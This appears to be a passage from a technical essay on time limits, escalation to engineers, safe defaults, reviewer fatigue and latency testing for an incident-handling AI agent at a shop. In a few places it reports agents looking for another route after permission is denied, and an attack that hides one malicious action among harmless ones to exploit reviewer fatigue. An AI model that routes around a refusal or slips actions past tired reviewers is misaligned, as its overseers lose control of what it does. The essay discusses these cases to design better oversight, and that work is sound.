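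EU = ∫₀ᵀ P(t)[Q_H(t) − W(t)] dt + [Q_A(T) − W(T)] ∫_T^∞ P(t) dt

P(t) is the probability density of an answer at time t, Q_H and Q_A are the expected quality of the human's and the agent's decisions, and W(t) is the harm done by waiting. The first term covers answers that arrive in time, and the second covers the agent's own decision if none does. A longer limit makes an answer more likely but increases the harm from waiting.

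Their strategies can also include an action that allows more time for a decision, such as moving a meeting back by 15 minutes. The shop's pause does the same. In the 300-second case, an engineer has time to decide only because the default runs first.

Simpler rules often leave out whether anyone will answer. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) considers an agent that can pass its task to a more reliable senior one. It should do so if its confidence b in its own answer satisfies

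b < r − γ/L + (T − t)κ/L

Here r is the senior's reliability, γ the cost of escalating, L the loss from an error, and (T − t)κ the cost of the steps the agent still has to take. With r = 97%, γ = 2, L = 100 and no steps left, the confidence threshold is 95%. After both checks, the shop's agent is 91% sure of its repair, so this rule would make it call even in the 300-second case, where the answer would come too late.

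Deciding when to call a person also requires knowing how often the agent is wrong. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) compares the cost of an error with the cost of human labour. It tests models on tasks such as demand forecasting and loan approval, and concludes that escalation behaviour differs between models and should be measured before deployment. The shop's software should therefore apply the rule, using error rates from rehearsals instead of the model's stated confidence.

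### Calling early while the agent keeps working

The agent can keep working while it waits for an answer. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models agents that each lack one piece of information and share one person, who is available only some of the time. An agent can search for the information, do work that doesn't depend on it, or send the person a question. It can keep searching after it asks, and it withdraws the question if it finds the answer. The model has separate penalties for notifying the person, for answering and for delay, so a withdrawn question incurs only the notification penalty.

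An agent with other useful work to do may be better off asking sooner, because the person can answer while that work continues. Repeated failures are another reason to ask. If the information exists with probability p, and each search finds existing information with probability α, the chance that the next search succeeds after k failures is

pα(1 − α)ᵏ / [1 − p + p(1 − α)ᵏ]

With p = 60% and α = 50%, this chance falls from 30% at first to 21% after one failure and 14% after two.

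The shop could call an engineer as soon as the alert arrives, instead of waiting until the default starts at 120 seconds. Suppose each 30 seconds of the pause loses 1 unit. Calling early saves 4 units if the default runs, but wastes 2 if the agent repairs the fault by itself. If d is the chance that the default runs, the early call is worthwhile when 4d is more than 2(1 − d), so d must be above one third.

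If the agent can withdraw the call before the engineer responds, and the notification alone costs 0.5 units, d only has to be above one ninth. A typical run takes 168 seconds, just under the 180 seconds the engineer takes to respond. But at night even a withdrawn call wakes someone, so it probably costs nearly as much as an answered one.

Calls become harder to schedule when several agents share one engineer, because each answer delays the others. Wang and colleagues prove that no rule that treats each task separately is always best. Their policy estimates how much each pair of tasks would delay each other. In 864 simulated cases, its average cost was within 0.07% of the lowest possible and 18–31% below that of three common rules. The model assumes that every answer is correct and that the agents know the probabilities, so the improvement would probably be smaller in practice.

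### When nobody answers

A time limit on waiting for a person helps only if the agent then takes a sensible action. Scerri and colleagues gave members of their research group software assistants that could reschedule meetings. In an early version, an assistant that had learned to leave a decision to its user waited indefinitely for an answer while colleagues sat in the meeting room. The researchers then added a five-minute limit, after which the assistant decided for itself. One assistant wrongly cancelled the group's weekly meeting when the time ran out, and another delayed a meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time.

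Developers can also send reminders and contact someone else before the time limit expires. In an example for approving expenses, Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop patterns* sets a limit of seven days, with a reminder after four hours and escalation to a manager after 24 hours. When the limit expires, the developer can escalate or reject the request. The sample code reports an escalation to a manager but then stops with an error, so a developer who copies it has to add the escalation itself.

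The shop needs the same steps within minutes. In *Customers over control*, an engineer at incident.io describes getting a push notification and a text message at once, and a phone call two minutes later. For the milder fault, the shop could use this schedule:

| Time after the alert | What the program does |
|---|---|
| 170 s | Sends the first engineer a push notification and a text message |
| 290 s | Phones the first engineer |
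| 470 s | Calls a second engineer if the first hasn't responded |
| 1,370 s | Stops making new calls whose answer it would wait for |
| 1,670 s | Closes the request and runs the safe default |

The request expires at 1,670 seconds because a later answer would leave less than the 130-second reserve.

According to incident.io, the first person on call should miss fewer than 20% of calls. If each of the shop's engineers has an 80% chance of answering in time, calling only the first has an expected loss of 6.8 units. Calling the second when the first doesn't answer lowers the expected loss to about 5.8, assuming the default's loss stays at 12. If one engineer missing a call doesn't make the other more likely to miss it, the chance that neither answers is 4%. The real chance is probably higher, since a network fault or a holiday can affect both.

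### Treating silence as refusal

Many programs treat an unanswered request as refused. *What Happens When Nobody Approves the Agent?* (El Bruno, 2026) describes a sample for Microsoft's Agent Framework in which an agent asks to buy ten shares in a simulated trade. The program asks the user up to five times and waits five seconds for each answer. It accepts a "yes" or "no" immediately and asks again if the user is silent or the answer is unclear. If the fifth attempt also gets no clear answer, the program refuses the trade. El Bruno sums up the principle as "Silence is not consent" and notes that the limits are deliberately short for a demonstration.

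Agno's *HITL Timeout Example*, by contrast, includes a setting that approves the action when time runs out. The program checks the limit only when something tells the workflow to continue, so a designer who needs an action at a precise moment has to add a separate timer.

A refusal also has to stay in force. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, points out that agents look for another route when someone denies them permission. If nobody answers a request to restart the database, the shop's agent might try to stop and start the database server instead. El Bruno's program guards against repeated requests by keeping a refusal in force until the user's next prompt.

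The program also needs a rule for late answers. In *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, a catalogue of decisions in the software around a model, Joshi (2026) recommends that stopping an agent should withdraw its open requests and make the program reject late answers. If the program restarts, it should treat any open request as refused. If the shop's engineer approves a rollback after the default action has started, the program should show the current state and ask again, because the situation the engineer was asked about has changed.

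Treating silence as a refusal is dangerous when the situation gets worse by itself, as it does while the shop's payments fail. The designer should then choose a third response to silence, besides approval and refusal. The United Nations regulation requires the system to keep driving while it asks the driver to take over, make the request more urgent within four seconds, and stop the car if the driver still hasn't taken over. The shop can similarly pause new orders when nobody answers. This doesn't treat silence as consent, because the engineers approved the pause before any incident.

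The program can also check beforehand whether anyone is there to answer. Under the regulation, a driver counts as unavailable unless the system has detected at least two signs of availability, such as blinking or a deliberate head movement, in the last 30 seconds. The system then warns the driver, and if the warning goes on for 15 seconds, it asks the driver to take over. The shop's program could ask the engineer on call to confirm at the start of each shift that they are available, and go straight to the second engineer if the first hasn't confirmed.

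### How too many requests affect judgment

A person who answers in time may still approve without looking. The practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping the review when short of time. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants in the human-in-the-loop condition approved 96 of 238 requests (40%) for actions that went beyond their task. Participants who had written their own permission policy approved 67% of the requests of this kind that they saw, but their policies had already settled other cases, so the higher rate doesn't show that writing a policy made them careless.

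Frequent requests also lead people to switch off approval. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had let the agent act without asking, sometimes because the alternative was answering hundreds of prompts per session. But approving less often doesn't always mean losing control. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites data from Anthropic suggesting that experienced users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt their agents more often.

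Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated how fatigue could make more oversight less safe. A program gave 125 proposed actions risk scores and sent those above a threshold to a reviewer. The reviewer's reliability after ℓ reviews was

r(ℓ) = max[0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C)]

The simulated reviewer catches every dangerous action in the first C reviews. Its catch rate then falls by 2 percentage points with each further review, to a minimum of 20%. With C = 25, the rate is 60% by the 45th review. The table compares sending the reviewer every action with sending only the safest share.

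| Reviewer's capacity C | Safest share to send | Dangerous actions that get through | If the reviewer gets everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

An attacker could exploit this fatigue by hiding one malicious action among harmless ones. With 50 harmless actions and a capacity of 25, the attack succeeded 40% of the time when the program sent the reviewer 88% of routine actions, and never when it sent 26%. The exact percentages mean little because they depend on an assumed fatigue curve that Turan didn't fit to real people, but the results do show why a designer shouldn't assume that an extra request can only help.

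Engineers already get many alerts that lead nowhere. incident.io's rough benchmark is 5–10 alerts per real incident at companies with fewer than 250 employees and 20–40 at larger ones. The shop can allow for this load by assigning a larger loss to each call. If a call at the end of a busy shift counts as a loss of 4 units instead of 2, the chance of a timely answer must be above 4/9 instead of 2/9 to justify calling, assuming the default's loss stays at 12 and the engineer's expected loss stays at 3. The 3 should rise too if tired engineers make more mistakes.

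### What the handover message has to contain

A request that shows only a command gives the person little to judge it by. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* gives the example of a prompt to run a setup script, which looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the information needed to judge an action may lie outside the action. For instance, whether a rollback is safe depends on what has happened to the database since the release.

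Too much detail is also a problem. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes the records that people have to review as dense, long and quickly produced. The shop's engineer has 120 seconds and shouldn't spend them reading a log. For the milder fault, the program could send this message:

> New orders have not reached the warehouse since 13:59. Release 4.2 went live at 13:50. At 14:00:30, the fault affected only servers running 4.2, which points to the release, but this test is wrong in about 14% of cases. The log search gave no result. The agent has not changed anything. You can either roll back to 4.1, which takes about 35 seconds and lets you reinstall 4.2 later, or restart the database, which cuts off payments in progress that nobody can restore. The agent stays in control until you take over. If nobody answers by 14:27:50, it will pause new orders.

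The message gives the symptoms, the evidence and its age, what is still unknown, and what the agent has already done. It then gives the choices, their effects, and what will happen if nobody answers. It would also have to mention any earlier command whose outcome was uncertain. Joshi recommends starting an approval request with the surrounding program's reason for asking, which means the person reads that before the model's account.

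Ordinary software should fill in the figures in a request to a person. The documentation for *human in the loop*, a small software project, includes a detailed sample request to roll back a faulty release. The request gives a 500% increase in the error rate as the reason, but its own figures show a rise from 0.3% to 15%, which is an increase of 4,900%. An engineer in a hurry might not notice such a mistake.

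The person may also want to change the proposed action instead of accepting or refusing it. The *Singapore Consensus* describes how Amazon's Bedrock Agents offers both a simple confirmation and a way to hand control back so that the person can change the details. At the shop, an engineer might roll back only half of the servers first.

A handover shouldn't reveal more than the decision requires. In the test that Shivam describes, some Meta employees worried that callers at outside call centres would receive sensitive information. The shop's engineer needs to know how many orders are stuck, but not the customers' names and addresses.

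### Acting first or asking first

The case for acting without waiting is strongest when harm grows faster than a person can respond. Suppose an intruder is copying 1,000 customer records a second from the shop's database. In the 300 seconds an engineer needs to respond and decide, the intruder would take 300,000 records, and the engineer could not get them back. An agent that blocked the connection at once would protect most of them.

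The United Nations regulation applies this reasoning to cars. If a collision is imminent, the system brakes or steers at once, without first asking the driver. After a severe failure, it may begin to stop the car immediately instead of waiting the usual 10 seconds.

The main objection is that fast responses to false alarms do harm too, and that an attacker could trigger them on purpose. Suppose that blocking a legitimate connection loses 5 units, while leaving a real attack alone for 300 seconds loses 200. Blocking at once is better if the chance p of a real attack satisfies

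200p > 5(1 − p)

which means that p has to be above about 2.4%. At a company with 40 alerts for every real incident, p could be as low as 2.5%, so immediate blocking would be only just worthwhile. The case is much weaker if the response shuts down the whole shop. The engineers should therefore approve only narrow, reversible responses in advance, such as blocking one connection for ten minutes, and have the agent call someone as soon as it has acted.

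Others would have the agent always ask before an action that nobody can undo. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a rule under which an agent escalates if its chance of success is too low, if the action is irreversible, or if it would spend more than a set amount. The argument for always asking, as for the shop's mandatory checks, is that it doesn't depend on the agent's estimate of a small chance of disaster.

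But the rule doesn't account for time or for whether anyone is available. Waiting can also be irreversible, as when an order expires before anyone responds. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that rules for transferring control to people must consider both reversibility and human availability. A hurried approval may also add little protection if people approve as many bad requests as they did in the permissions experiment.

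Requiring approval before a database restart would be sensible for the shop even in the 300-second case, because the agent can use the pause while it waits. The repair the agent chooses after both checks has an expected loss of 9 units on average, and the pause has a loss of 12, so the rule adds roughly 3 units of expected loss when it applies. The rule is justified if the agent's estimate leaves out even a 0.03% chance that a restart would corrupt the shop's records, a loss of 10,000 units.

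The choice is harder when no reversible action would keep the situation from getting worse. If the shop couldn't pause orders and nobody answered, the agent would have to either restart the database or let orders be lost, and neither could be undone. The engineers should make that choice before any alert, and write down what evidence the agent needs before it may restart the database without an answer.

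## Testing the limits and revising them

The shop's time limits, its safe default and its schedule for calling engineers are all based on estimates. The engineers can test them by running the agent through past and invented incidents and scoring the action taken in each. If the agent finds the right repair ten seconds too late, the program has already paused new orders, so the engineers should score the pause.

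Many evaluations report the average quality of an agent's answers and, separately, how often they arrive on time. An agent that is right in 90% of incidents and on time in 90% may still be late in the incidents where its answer would have helped most.

An agent can also time out after it has completed its task. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) graded coding agents on the state they had left when time ran out, and 11.8% of the timed-out runs passed. The shop's rollback may also have worked, even though the agent hit its limit before confirming it.

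### Decisions in a simulated laboratory

Barazandeh and colleagues measured how misleading the two averages can be. In their simulation, a model receives one, three or five noisy measurements of a sample of optical fibre or quantum dots (tiny semiconductor particles) and decides whether to accept it. Accepting a good sample earns one point, accepting a bad one loses one, and rejecting either earns nothing. There is also a tiny penalty for removing the sample, whether it is accepted or rejected. Because the researchers wrote the simulation, they can calculate the exact probability p that a sample is good. Accepting it is worth 2p − 1 points on average.

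Claude Haiku 5.5 made these decisions in two modes: fast mode, where it answered directly, and thinking mode, where it determined whether and how long to reason before answering. If the answer was late or unusable, the program rejected the sample, so the gain from an answer is its value minus the value of rejecting.

One fibre sample was 99.98% likely to be good. Fast mode wrongly rejected it after 0.9 seconds. Thinking mode accepted it after 3.7 seconds, but the deadline was 2.1 seconds, so the program rejected the sample. With a 60-second deadline, thinking mode accepted it in time and earned the point.

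### Why multiplying the averages goes wrong

Multiplying the average gain per answer by the fraction of answers that arrive in time overestimates the gain per decision when late answers are more valuable. Suppose every answer is usable and half arrive in time, with an average gain of 0.05 for on-time answers and 0.35 for late ones. The average gain across all answers is 0.2, so the predicted gain is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 per decision. Because late answers are discarded, the actual gain is 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025, a quarter of the prediction.

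For the general case, let π be the share of answers that are usable. Among those, let T be 1 for an on-time answer and 0 for a late one, and let v be the gain. The prediction is π E[T] E[v], but the delivered gain is π E[Tv], so

predicted − delivered = π E[T] E[v] − π E[Tv] = −π Cov(T, v)

The covariance, Cov(T, v), is the average of the product of T and v minus the product of their averages. When the more valuable answers tend to be late, the covariance is negative and the prediction is too high.

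Now let t be the on-time share, and let v_on and v_late be the average gains of on-time and late answers. Then E[v] = t v_on + (1 − t) v_late and E[Tv] = t v_on, which gives

predicted − delivered = π t (1 − t)(v_late − v_on)

In the example, late answers gain 0.3 more than on-time ones, so the prediction is too high by 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.075. The error is zero if all answers are on time, all are late, or late and on-time answers are equally valuable. For a given difference in value, the error is largest when half the answers are on time.

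### Replaying 1,200 decisions

To measure the error, Barazandeh and colleagues allowed 60 seconds and collected a fast and a thinking answer to each of 1,200 new decisions. They then compared each recorded arrival time with shorter deadlines. The table shows the results for a 2.1-second deadline, with gains in points per decision.

| | Fast mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Answers on time | 96% | 45% |
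| Average gain, all answers | 0.050 | 0.161 |
| Average gain, on-time answers | 0.050 | 0.051 |
| Average gain, late answers | 0.044 | 0.251 |
| Predicted gain | 0.048 | 0.073 |
| Delivered gain | 0.048 | 0.023 |

Thinking mode was predicted to produce the larger gain, but fast mode's actual gain was twice as large. Some of the error comes from mixing different kinds of decision. When the researchers made the prediction separately within 12 groups of similar decisions and averaged the results, the predicted gain for thinking mode fell to 0.047, still about twice the actual gain.

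Thinking mode did so poorly because the answers that arrived in time had used hardly any thinking. The model had answered directly in 96% of them. Answers with more than 400 tokens of reasoning gained 0.53 points on average, but none arrived within 2.1 seconds. These figures don't show that the extra reasoning caused the higher gains, because harder decisions may both take longer and offer more to gain.

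A repeat with 300 new decisions produced a similar error. Late thinking answers gained 0.206 points and on-time ones gained 0.066. This time thinking mode delivered slightly more than fast mode, but the difference could be due to chance. So the evidence that the two averages overstate thinking mode's value is stronger than the evidence about which mode is better at 2.1 seconds.

The effect may also depend on the model. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, the researchers did not detect a benefit from thinking, or a change in that benefit between deadlines of 2.1 and 60 seconds. Sonnet's fast mode already did about as well as Haiku's thinking mode, so there may have been little left to gain.

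In a comparison of four models, the best choice depended on the deadline. Claude Opus 5.5 would have gained 0.454 points per decision if every answer had counted, but with a 2.1-second deadline it gained only 0.047, while Sonnet's fast mode gained 0.284. At deadlines of 4 seconds or more, a faster and more expensive version of Opus did best. Judging the models by the two averages instead of the gain delivered by the deadline rarely changed which one looked like the best value for money, so a designer who uses the averages may choose the right model but overestimate its gain.

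### How the default changes the score

Haiku's prompt didn't state what would happen after a late answer, so Barazandeh and colleagues could rescore the same answers with an unsafe default that accepts the sample. Under that default, an answer adds value only by rejecting a bad sample. The two averages then understated thinking mode's advantage at 4 and 6 seconds in both runs, but the runs gave conflicting results at 2.1 seconds.

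The error probably reversed because thinking mode rejected samples faster than it accepted them. In the first run, the median times were about 2.0 seconds for rejections and 4.6 seconds for acceptances. When accepting was the default, rejections were the useful answers, so the useful answers were more likely to arrive in time. Late answers also did more harm. In the first run, thinking mode went from 0.025 points behind fast mode at 2.1 seconds to 0.222 points behind.

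Which agent is best also depends on how much harm running late causes. *Intelligence Under Time Constraints* (2026) distinguishes between maximising the value of on-time answers and maximising quality while keeping missed deadlines below a set share, and notes that systems can rank differently under these two goals. Suppose one version of the shop's agent is late in 2% of incidents and otherwise does 2 units better than the default, while another is late in 6% and otherwise does 3 units better. If the default still runs early enough to keep its loss at 12 units, the versions gain 1.96 and 2.82 units on average. The second is better, but it would fail a rule that allows only 5% of decisions to be late.

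If a late decision instead delays the default past 150 seconds, the default's loss rises by 68 units to 80. The first version then gains 0.6 units and the second loses 1.3.

### Requesting both modes at once

Barazandeh and colleagues used recorded answers to test the rule of requesting a fast and a thinking answer together. The rule's small average gain came from the short deadlines. With a 2.1-second deadline, it used the thinking answer in 327 of 600 decisions, the fast answer in 272 and the default once. It scored 0.052 points per decision, against 0.035 for the better single mode. At 10 and 60 seconds, it gained nothing because nearly every thinking answer arrived in time.

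In the larger live test, with 600 new decisions at 2.1 and 4 seconds, the rule scored 0.0125 points more than the better single mode. The 95% confidence interval, −0.0008 to 0.0233, includes zero, so the rule may have no benefit. Sending the two requests together changed the typical delay by at most 3%.

In another comparison, the researchers paired Haiku's fast mode with Opus and predicted from recorded answers that the pair would deliver 0.141 points by 2.1 seconds. The live pair delivered 0.085, because Haiku gave a different answer in 23 of 240 decisions. The shop should therefore run a promising rule live before relying on it.

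### When to start the clock

The clock should start when the information becomes available, because the starting point can greatly change the results. In tests by Barazandeh and colleagues, preparing each request and waiting for a turn to send it took a median of 4.6 seconds. Fast mode almost always met a 2.1-second deadline when the clock started at sending, but at least 96.5% of answers in both modes were late when it started as the information became available.

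Most of that wait came from the researchers' rule that requests be at least six seconds apart, so the figures will differ for other systems. But a designer who started the clock when the request was sent would blame the model for delays it didn't cause, or miss the other delays. The shop's test should record when the alert fired, when the agent read it and when the first model call went out.

### Replaying past incidents at several deadlines

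The easiest test is to give the agent the alert and readings from a past incident and time its decision. *AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) describes a tool that records every response an agent gets from its tools and returns the same response when a later run makes a matching call. If the agent takes a new path, its later calls go to live tools, which for the shop would be the test copy. The replay should reproduce how long each response took, because otherwise every check will look fast.

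The engineers can then score the same runs at several deadlines, such as 200, 250, 300 and 400 seconds. *MAServeBench* (2026), which tests systems of many cooperating agents, set its main deadline at 1.5 times the 95th-percentile time under light load, then rescored the runs at other deadlines. Two designs tied when both met a loose deadline or both missed a strict one, so the shop should include deadlines that only some runs meet.

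Rescoring assumes that the agent behaves the same way under each deadline. In the laboratory decisions, telling the agent the real deadline instead of 60 seconds changed the delivered gain by no more than about 0.02 points, though the data are consistent with a change of up to 0.048. Agents in negotiations responded much more strongly to a countdown, so the shop should also rerun the agent at the limits it plans to use.

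Some runs should have a very long limit, to distinguish an agent that is slow from one that can't do the task. In tests by Buchanan and colleagues, more than half of the failed runs timed out. With GPT-5.4, the agent program Codex scored about 20 percentage points higher than Terminus-2, another agent program. Most of that gap disappeared when the researchers extended the time limits up to 32-fold, so Terminus-2 had mainly been slower.

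Untimed tests alone can lead developers to choose the wrong settings. *JevSpawn* (2026) reports results for an agent playing the number puzzle 2048. Without a deadline, raising the limit on rounds from 36 to 108 increased the average score from 315 to 1,102. With a 300-second deadline, 85% of the 108-round games timed out and scored zero, and the average was 125.

### Delaying and blocking tools

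Past incidents may not include every failure the limits must handle, so the engineers should create some. They can delay the log search by a minute, block it, lose the reply to a rollback command, or return an old error rate as if it were new. Mazumder and Lia's tool can inject 12 types of fault, then rerun the agent against the same fault after the developer tries a fix. The best of five agents passed 105 of 120 such scenarios, and the weakest passed 77. Most failures were silent, with the agent confidently using a wrong result, so a test that checks only for crashes and error messages would miss them.

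*Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) also varies whether a fault is permanent, transient or intermittent. The right response depends on which it is. A short retry may work if the shop's log search fails once, but if it fails every time, the agent should move on to another check or to the default.

Engineers comparing two versions of an agent should test both with the same faults. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) does this, and sets the chance of a fault for each tool call. If that chance is 10%, an agent that makes three calls has a 27% chance of at least one fault, and one that makes ten has a 65% chance. The extra calls should count against the agent that makes ten, since they would add the same risk in a real incident.

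The engineers should also cut off the model service during each stage. The program should still stop waiting at the limit, cancel any search it has abandoned and pause new orders before 300 seconds have passed, because none of this should depend on the model.

### Testing under load

An agent that meets its time limits when running alone may miss them when other agents share its model server. Barazandeh and colleagues tested this with Qwen3-8B on one graphics processor, sending either 8 or 56 requests at once with a 45-second deadline. The table gives averages for the thinking-mode answers they scored.

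| | 8 requests | 56 requests |
|---|---|---|
| Wait before sending | 0.1 s | 0.7 s |
| Wait for the first token | 2.0 s | 9.3 s |
| Writing the answer | 37.3 s | 77.4 s |
| Total | 39.4 s | 87.4 s |
| Speed of each answer | 35.8 tokens/s | 17.4 tokens/s |
| Output of the whole server | 140 tokens/s | 438 tokens/s |
| Usable answers on time | 79.2% | 1.4% |

The server's total output tripled, but almost every thinking answer now arrived too late to use. Most of the added delay came from slower writing rather than a longer wait to start. At the higher load, the longest answer that could meet the deadline fell from about 1,500 tokens to about 600, and half the thinking answers were longer than 1,260.

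The fast answers were only seven tokens long and all arrived in time, but their average delay rose from 2.6 to 14.2 seconds. A similar slowdown would disrupt the shop's plan to call a faster model 8 seconds before reasoning has to end.

Requests that arrive all at once strain a server more than ordinary traffic does. In a separate test, up to 56 simulated laboratories working normally in fast mode didn't overload the same processor. But the burst test is more relevant to the shop, because one outage can trigger many alerts at once.

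Engineers should raise the load in steps, because delays can grow abruptly. *A Controlled Experimental Evaluation of Configuration and Cache Architecture in LLM Serving* (2026) measured one server running with its default settings. The median time to produce the first token was 0.52 seconds when 0.12 multi-step agent jobs arrived per second, and 45.5 seconds when 0.28 arrived per second.

The program that generates the load can also distort the results. *LLMRunner* (2026) distinguishes open-loop tests, which send requests at a set rate, from closed-loop tests, in which each simulated user waits for a reply before sending another request. A closed-loop test therefore sends fewer requests when the system is slow. Tene (2013), in *Coordinated Omission*, named this problem and warned that it can make percentiles useless.

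Suppose a test is meant to send one request per second for 600 seconds, and the server normally answers in a tenth of a second but freezes for 60 seconds. A single closed-loop user records one very slow request and about 540 fast ones, so the 99th percentile is still a tenth of a second. But 60 requests should have gone out during the freeze. If the test measures each wait from when the request was due, the 99th percentile is about 54 seconds.

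*How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends counting from the intended sending time for this reason. *Serve Now or Improve Later?* (2026) does this, and includes failed requests in the total when calculating how many went wrong. The shop needs an open-loop test because new alerts arrive whether or not its agents have finished with the old ones.

The engineers should also check that their load-testing tool reaches the request rate they set. Chandrasekar and Kramberger (2026), in *Identifying and Mitigating Systemic Measurement Bias in Production LLM Inference Benchmarks*, set two common tools to send 1,000 requests per second, but the tools reached only 146 and 443. The overloaded tools added up to 58 seconds of delay, even though the simulated server responded almost instantly. The shop will send far fewer requests, but a small test machine can also fall behind.

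### Leaving calls unanswered

In the last test, the program calls engineers who have agreed not to answer. For the milder fault, it should go through its whole schedule of calls, then close the request and pause new orders at 1,670 seconds. Someone then approves the old request at 1,700 seconds, and the program should reject the approval. It should also record that nobody answered the question. In *AutoSwarm* (2026), when a wait for another agent's reply expires, the system keeps the question open and doesn't treat the missing result as accepted.

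Answered calls need testing too. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* recommends occasionally showing reviewers an incorrect proposal, with the action blocked so that approving it does no harm. If the shop's engineers approve a rollback to a version that doesn't exist, they probably aren't reading the requests. The same source recommends recording what the agent does while it waits.

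If the default runs on time in all 60 rehearsals, its true failure rate could still be almost 5%, because a system that fails 5% of the time would pass all 60 independent tests about one time in 22.

### What to record

| Stage | What the program should record |
|---|---|
| Observation | When the alert fired, when the agent read it, the age of each reading, and which readings never arrived |
| Investigation | When each check started and ended, its time limit, and whether its result changed the preferred repair |
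| Reasoning | The wait for the first token, the number of tokens, and the action preferred when time ran out |
| Action | The command and its key, when the program sent it, when it took effect, and any retries |
| Verification | Which measurement arrived, when, and whether payments worked |
| Calls to engineers | When the call went out, when someone acknowledged and answered it, and whether the answer changed the action |

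For the whole run, the program should record the deadline, the load on the model server, which action ran and what it achieved. Engineers should later add which repair would have been right.

The record of a timed-out run should still include its other results. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* tells reviewers to record both a timeout and a wrong answer if a run has both. If the agent was heading for the wrong repair when its time ran out, a longer limit would have let it carry out that repair.

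The shop's log should also have a separate entry for "never reported", so that a missing report isn't mistaken for a long duration. *When Agent Metrics Measure Different Things* (2026) examined 8,395 recorded durations from one agent system. In 121 cases the program had never reported back, and the recorded value was 24.86 days, the largest number of milliseconds a common type of counter can hold. Removing those 121 values lowered the mean from about 12 hours to 3.5 hours but barely changed the median, which was under two seconds.

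### Runs that hit the limit

When the program stops a log search at 90 seconds, the record shows only that the search needed more than 90 seconds. Leaving such runs out of the data makes the limit look more than long enough. In the shop's rehearsals, 90 of 100 searches finished within 70 seconds, four more within 90 and three more within 110. Without the six searches that took longer than 90 seconds, 90 of the remaining 94, or 96%, finished within 70 seconds. A 70-second limit then appears long enough for 95% of searches, but it would stop one in ten.

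If the engineers lower the limit to 70 seconds and again leave timed-out searches out of the data, searches will seem even faster, and the engineers may lower the limit again.

Recording the stopped searches as taking exactly 90 seconds doesn't solve the problem, because both methods underestimate the true running time (*Machine Learning for Online Algorithm Selection under Censored Feedback*, 2021). The effect can be large, since the cut-off stopped 11–38% of runs in the experiments from *Efficient Benchmarking of Algorithm Configuration Procedures via Model-Based Surrogates* (2017).

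A standard solution is the Kaplan–Meier estimator, which *Too much information* (2022) applies to programs that their researchers couldn't afford to run to the end. It estimates the share of runs that last longer than t:

S(t) = ∏ (1 − dᵢ/nᵢ), over all finishing times tᵢ ≤ t

Here dᵢ is the number of runs that finish at time tᵢ, and nᵢ is the number still running just before tᵢ. A stopped run counts in nᵢ until it stops.

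Suppose the shop gave half of its 100 searches a limit of 70 seconds and the other half 110. By 70 seconds, 90 searches have finished, and the shorter limit stops five of the ten still running. Two of the remaining five finish by 90 seconds. The estimated share that takes longer than 90 seconds is 0.10 × (1 − 2/5) = 6%, which matches the full data. Dropping the five stopped searches would give 3 out of 95, or about 3%.

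The method assumes that the limit is unrelated to how slow a search would have been. If the engineers used the short limit only on busy days, the estimate would be too optimistic. The method also can't estimate what happens beyond the longest limit. The simplest remedy is to let late work finish during rehearsals but still cancel it in real incidents. Barazandeh and colleagues let late answers finish in their load test, so they know that one in ten thinking answers under heavy load took more than 126 seconds.

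### Working out what to change

Frequent overruns don't always call for a longer limit. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026) describes a run in which Grok 4.6 only had to report the status of an order. It found the status, but kept asking for a PIN it didn't need and made 18 attempts to log the customer in, until the 600-second limit ended the run. With more time, it would probably have made more failed login attempts.

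Timeouts can also have different causes. In *VEX-Bench* (2026), most timeouts came from two models. One tended to analyze large codebases at length, while the other mostly waited for slow responses from its model service. Shorter investigations would have helped the first model, and a faster service would have helped the second.

These patterns in the shop's records would suggest different changes:

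| Pattern | Likely cause | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| One tool is slow even under light load | Slow tool | Speed up the tool or replace the check |
| Many stages overrun together when load is high | Too little capacity | Add capacity or use a faster model |
| Late results would often have changed the repair, and later stages have slack | Limit too short | Give the stage more time |
| Late results would rarely have changed the repair | Check not worth its time | Drop the check |
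| The default often runs, and the agent's recorded choice was usually right | Limit or threshold too strict | Act on the recorded choice more often |
| The default runs on time but losses are high | Wrong default | Choose another default or start it earlier |
| Engineers often answer after the request has closed | Calls go out too late | Call earlier, or act first and then call |

An overloaded server doesn't always need more hardware. *When Does Decomposition Help?* (2026) reports two set-ups that each failed about 90% of requests under heavy load. One used 99.7% of its processor capacity, but the other used only 50%, probably because one phase of the work was overloaded while the hardware for the other phase sat idle. The second set-up might have needed only a different division of the work.

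Needless calls are harder to identify than overruns. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026) suggests that an agent that often declines to decide may lack tools or knowledge, or may have unclear policies or badly set limits on what it may do alone. The shop should therefore sort its calls by reason. If most follow a failed log search, repairing the search would help more than changing the threshold for calling.

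Calls to engineers can be worth making even when the approval rate is high. Suppose engineers accept the agent's repair in 95% of calls and correctly change it in the other 5%, each time avoiding a loss of 100 units. The average call then saves 5 units and costs 2. The calls become needless only if engineers change the repair in fewer than 2% of them. But if the engineers also approve deliberately wrong proposals, the low rate of changes may only mean that they have stopped checking.

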